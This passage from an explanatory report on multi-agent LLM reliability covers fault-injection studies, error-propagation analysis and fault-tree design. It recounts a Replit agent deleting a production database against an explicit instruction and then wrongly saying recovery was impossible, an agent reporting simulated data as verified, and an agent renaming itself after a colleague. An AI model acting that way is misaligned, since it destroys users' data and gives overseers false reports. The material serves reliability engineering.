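They also tested repair by disabling the functions of selected agents, then restoring one agent's original instructions. When their method chose which agent to restore, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the intact system's 0.32. Repairing one well-chosen agent can therefore recover nearly all the lost accuracy, at least when the fault is a missing instruction and the original is available.

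### Loud and quiet faults

Some communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026), so researchers insert them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes tool faults by whether the agent receives an error message. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter are loud, while a silently altered result is quiet. Loud and quiet faults correspond to signalled and unsignalled failures in conventional systems.

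Retrying a request can fix an obvious failure, such as a tool that was briefly unavailable. It does little to correct a false statement already in the agent's input, because the next attempt starts from the same statement. Consistent with this, *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports a sharp difference in recovery between tool faults and latent faults, and that retrying didn't repair the latent ones.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) inserted 15 types of fault into three systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. One, MetaGPT, is a pipeline of agents that write software. Another, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables, and one of its agents checks the answers and sends incorrect ones back for revision. The next table shows, for the tasks a system solved without a fault, the share it still solved when one was inserted.

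| Inserted fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody can carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Unclear division of roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An instruction to trust other agents unconditionally | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | At most 14% | 17–41% |

The loop did better in every row, but wrong instructions from the user did great damage in both systems, as shared errors did in Yu and colleagues' tests. Jia and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result in the third row to its following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Ordinary code handled some other faults well. MetaGPT still solved over 93% of its tasks when agents received duplicate or misdirected messages, because its software filters these messages before they reach any model.

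The two systems performed different tasks, so part of the difference between these percentages may come from the tasks and not the loop. Each task also ran only once per condition. Since a language model can give different answers to the same question, some tasks would have failed on a second attempt without any fault, and the fault may not be what pushed a score slightly below 100%. The 0% is also odd, because an agent that trusts its colleagues should still succeed when they are right. The inserted instruction probably disrupted the pipeline in other ways too.

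The origin of each fault in this study is certain, but the faults were synthetic. GPT-5 labelled how the agents reacted, and its labels agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that results from three architectures don't establish a general preference for loops.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also found large differences between arrangements of agents. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. In the best case, adding an agent that inspected and corrected messages recovered 96.4% of the errors.

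### Evidence that the agents didn't use

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied naturally occurring errors in 95 failed runs from two public collections. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then traced that fault step by step.

The faults usually entered early, a median of 18% of the way through the run, and made a median of five hops before the failure became visible. Wang and colleagues sort a system's state into six domains, including task state, messages and the environment. In 43 runs, the error crossed at least three of them. The common path resembled the one in the online shop, with a false statement in one agent's task state passing to another agent, which acted on it.

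In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs an agent, a tool or a checking component flagged a problem, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that still contained the false statement and soon got stuck in the same way.

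These figures don't measure how often agents repair errors. All 95 runs failed, and the method selects a fault that persisted until the failure, so successful repairs are missing almost by definition. To estimate r in the chain formula, researchers would have to examine successful runs in the same way. Knowing that a run failed also makes the decisive clue in its log easier to find.

The labels are less certain than in the injection studies. A language model, Claude, read every log and identified where the error began, and no person repeated the work to measure agreement. The only outside comparison covers 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. The two labels were within one step of each other in 52 of these runs. Claude's label was earlier in 37 of the 88 and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural, because the human label marks the step whose correction would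 have prevented the failure, which may not be where the error began.

Human annotators can miss a fault in the conventional software. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of a collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25 failures.

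Wang and colleagues judge that saving an agent's state and restoring it after an error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring is also risky when an agent has already acted on an outside system. A conventional program can repeat a payment request with the same identification number, so the bank can ignore the duplicate. A restored agent writes the request again, possibly in a different form, and may pay twice.

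None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, but Wang and colleagues describe another run that did. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", a change that restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have undone. It then sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

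### Two incidents with production systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin, who described the episode in public posts, had told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

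The agent wrote afterwards that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". A model's explanation of its own action is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of what happened. If the query results were in fact empty, the deletion began with a misread observation, as in the online shop.

The error reached the data because the agent had permission to change the production database while it was still developing the application. Lemkin's ban on changes was only a sentence in the agent's input, and no software required him to confirm the command. The agent then told him that restoring the data was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, this second error could have made the loss permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases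 and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services system the previous December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI, saying they had given the engineer using Kiro broader permissions than expected. It said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

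The two explanations are compatible. The agent's choice and the excessive permission would be inputs to the same AND gate, so removing either would have prevented the interruption. Permissions are easier to fix, because an administrator can inspect and test them, while nobody can list every situation in which a model will choose to delete something.

### What carries over from fault trees and contracts

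A fault tree is useful for the conventional barriers around an agent. Let the top event be permanent loss of a company's customer data. Suppose the agent wrongly requests a deletion in one task out of 1,000, the person who must confirm it approves it one time in ten, and the backup is unusable one time in 100. If these events are independent, the data are lost with probability

10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per task

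If the same deletion also removes the backups, the last factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 10⁻⁴. If there is also no confirmation, it rises to 10⁻³. The agent is the same in all three cases. The shared password plays the same role as the car's single brake controller, and the remedy is to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. The 0.1 for confirmation will probably rise if almost every request is harmless, like the car supervisor's chance of overlooking a miss.

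The first number, 10⁻³, is the least reliable. Like the detector's miss rate, it depends on the inputs, which here include the wording of the instructions. A new model version can also change it suddenly. A component failure table is no easier to write for an agent than for the detector, because nobody can list every false statement a message might contain or every command an agent might write.

Contracts work well where the agent's text becomes a tool call. The shop could replace general database access with a deletion tool that checks when each account last placed an order and refuses to delete it if that was less than two years ago. As long as the order records are right and the agent has no other way to delete accounts, no active customer loses an account, regardless of how the language model behaves or what the agents write to each other.

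Messages between agents are harder to check, because the receiver can't tell from the words "confirmed inactive" whether the claim is true. The sender's harness can attach the query, the number of results and the warning that the list was incomplete, so that the receiver has some evidence to check. Wang and colleagues judged that recording the source of every stored fact would have been the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other measure. They also judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the runs. They did not rerun the agents to test either measure, and a reviewer using a similar model may make the same mistakes.

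Some errors break none of the rules for what agents pass to each other. In ten of the runs, the coordinating agent passed a garbled or different task to its team, so the others worked on a question that the user hadn't asked. Checking their answer against the task they received would not have revealed the error, so the check has to use the user's original words.
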